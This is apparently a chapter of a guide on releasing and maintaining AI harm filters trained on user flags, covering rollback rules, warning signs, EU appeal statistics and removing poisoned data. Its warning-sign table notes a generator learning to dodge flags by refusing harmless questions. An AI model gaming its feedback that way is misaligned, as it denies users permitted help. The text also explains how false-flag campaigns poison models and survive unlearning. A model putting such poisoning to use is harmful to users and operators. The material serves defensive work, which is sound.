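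A small release is a poor test for rare harm, so most of that testing has to use the anchor set. If 1% of the invented service's users get the new filter, they see 10,000 answers a day. At the old filter's miss rate, only one harmful answer a day would get through. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take more than three weeks, even if reviewers found every miss and the comparison group were the same size.

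Some accounts should stay on the same old version through several releases. Suppose each new filter wrongly blocks 20% more harmless answers than the last, and the company rejects any filter that raises the rate of wrongful blocks by more than half a percentage point. The rate could go from 1% to 1.2%, 1.44%, 1.73% and 2.07% without breaking the rule. Comparing the newest filter with the one these accounts still use would show that the rate had doubled. People in this group miss out on safety improvements, so the group should be small and still receive urgent fixes.

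The company should write down its rollback conditions before the release, when nobody has a result to defend yet. For example, it might return to the old filter if wrongful blocks exceed 1.5% for any group, or if the filter catches less than 88% of the harmful anchor examples. The rules should also give weight to expert testers' doubts. OpenAI overrode such doubts when it released a GPT-4o update that it later had to withdraw. If the company checks for a statistically significant change every day for ten days, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. It can require stronger evidence at each check or accept some unnecessary rollbacks.

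### Warning signs after release

Most warning signs have more than one possible cause, so each calls for a check before anyone retrains again.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flags fall but audited harm does not | Users have given up on flagging, or the remaining harm is of a kind they don't flag | Types of harm in a random sample |
| A few accounts supply most of a topic's flags | A false-flag campaign, or a small group with a valid complaint | A random sample of the flagged answers |
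| Refusals rise | The generator has learned to avoid flags by refusing, or the filter blocks more | Refusals and blocks separately, on harmless questions |
| Error rates diverge between groups | Biased flags, or reviewers who rely more on the filter for one group | Labels from people who know that group's language |
| Scores alternate between high and low from one version to the next | Blocking removes the flags, and engineers count the silence as harmlessness | Whether the training data include reviewed blocked outputs |

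### Appeals as counter-evidence

Appeals can expose wrongful blocks. If reviewers keep reversing blocks on one topic, the flags that led the filter to block it are worth rechecking.

Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions when users appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms had reversed almost 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' own systems. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, tallied very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found full or partial reversals in 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any one service.

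These percentages are shares of appealed decisions, not of all decisions. The European Commission's public database received about 3.7 billion reports of moderation decisions in the six months to around August 2026. Maynard's 17.7 million reversals would be about 0.5% of that total, though the dates and categories don't match exactly. That would be the overall error rate if every unappealed decision was correct. If unappealed decisions were wrong as often as appealed ones, the rate would be 39%. Appeals alone aren't enough to tell where in that range the true rate lies.

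Users can take a dispute further, to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe (2026), which disagreed with platforms in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could review the content. It decided another 7,378 cases for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Counting these defaults would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but they are not evidence of whether a post was harmful and should never be used as labels. Defaults may also explain much of the 85.5% success rate that Maynard found across such bodies.

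These disputes can correct wrongly rejected flags as well as wrongful removals. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of decisions to leave up challenged content. Engineers who label content "harmless" whenever a platform rejects a flag would therefore mislabel many of these disputed cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues suggest in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms use well-reasoned rulings to adjust automated thresholds. Some of them work for a dispute body, which benefits if platforms value its rulings, but a written reason is more useful to an engineer than a reversal without one.

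Even a good appeals system misses many mistakes, because users may not realise that a filter intervened. EU law requires platforms to tell users when they restrict content and why, as the European Commission explains, but a chatbot may give no such notice when it refuses a question or leaves a detail such as a dose out of its answer.

Others know about the block but don't appeal. *AppealMod* (2023), a study of appeals on Reddit, notes that many users do not know how to write one. People who asked about something private, such as self-harm or sexual health, may not want a stranger to read the conversation. Suppose groups A and B each suffer 1,000 wrongful blocks, and A's members appeal 10% of theirs but B's members appeal only 2%. The company would see 100 appeals from A and 20 from B, and retraining on those appeals would mostly fix A's problems.

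People can also abuse appeals, since a spammer has a reason to contest even a correct block. Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, nearly all at YouTube, but only 438 for manifestly unfounded flags. Successful appeals are worth investigating, but they need the same checks as flags and should stay separate from the random part of the anchor set.

### Rolling back and removing bad data

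A company can restore an old model quickly only if it has kept a working copy, along with the matching threshold, system prompt and training data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the lack of version control or a rollback strategy as a common failure in handling poisoned data. AI News reports that a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires recovery plans that can restore a "known good state". Bursztein also advised companies to rehearse their response, including how to halt processing and whom to call.

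The previous version may not be safe to restore. If a campaign of false flags began three months ago, several releases may have learned from it, and the company has to go back to the last one trained before it started. That version will lack every improvement made since, so the company may need to block newer scams by other means while it retrains. It also has to pause automatic retraining, or the next version will learn from the same false flags.

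The surest way to remove the flags' influence is to retrain without them. This is affordable for a small filter, but a single training run for a large generator can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). However, developers usually train on feedback late in the process, so they can often restart from a copy saved before they used the flags and repeat only the later stages.

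Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model to remove the effect of chosen examples. It is meant to take less computation than retraining, but it is not yet a dependable substitute. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. No method undid every type of attack, even when given all the poisoned examples. *Position* (2026) draws on such results to argue that unlearning should be judged by whether the unwanted behaviour disappears, not just by whether a model stops repeating particular outputs. After removing false flags about the religious community, a company should therefore test new questions about it as well as the answers that the campaign flagged.

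Retraining also fails if investigators miss some of the bad data. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) showed that the missed examples bring the fault back, most strongly when they share a pattern. Random mislabelling mainly affects the mislabelled examples themselves. But when bad examples share a pattern, as coordinated flags against one topic do, a model can learn it from a few cases and apply it to others.

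In the earlier example, a campaign supplied 1,000 false "harmful" labels, compared with 200 accurate answers labelled harmless. If investigators find 800 of the false labels, the remaining 200 still match the number of harmless labels, and the filter could go on blocking accurate answers.

Schoepf and colleagues' own method adds spare capacity to the model, steers the corrupted patterns into that capacity and then switches it off. It was the only method they tested that worked well across all their combinations of pattern and discovery rate, but the tests used small image classifiers, not harm filters or chatbots.

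For a filter trained on flags, it is safer to discard every unreviewed flag on the affected topic from the campaign period, including the honest ones. In the example, this loses 200 correct flags a month unless reviewers check and restore them. The company should then add reviewed harmless answers on the topic before it retrains, and keep them for later rounds. Gmail's attackers kept coming back, so a company should expect another campaign.
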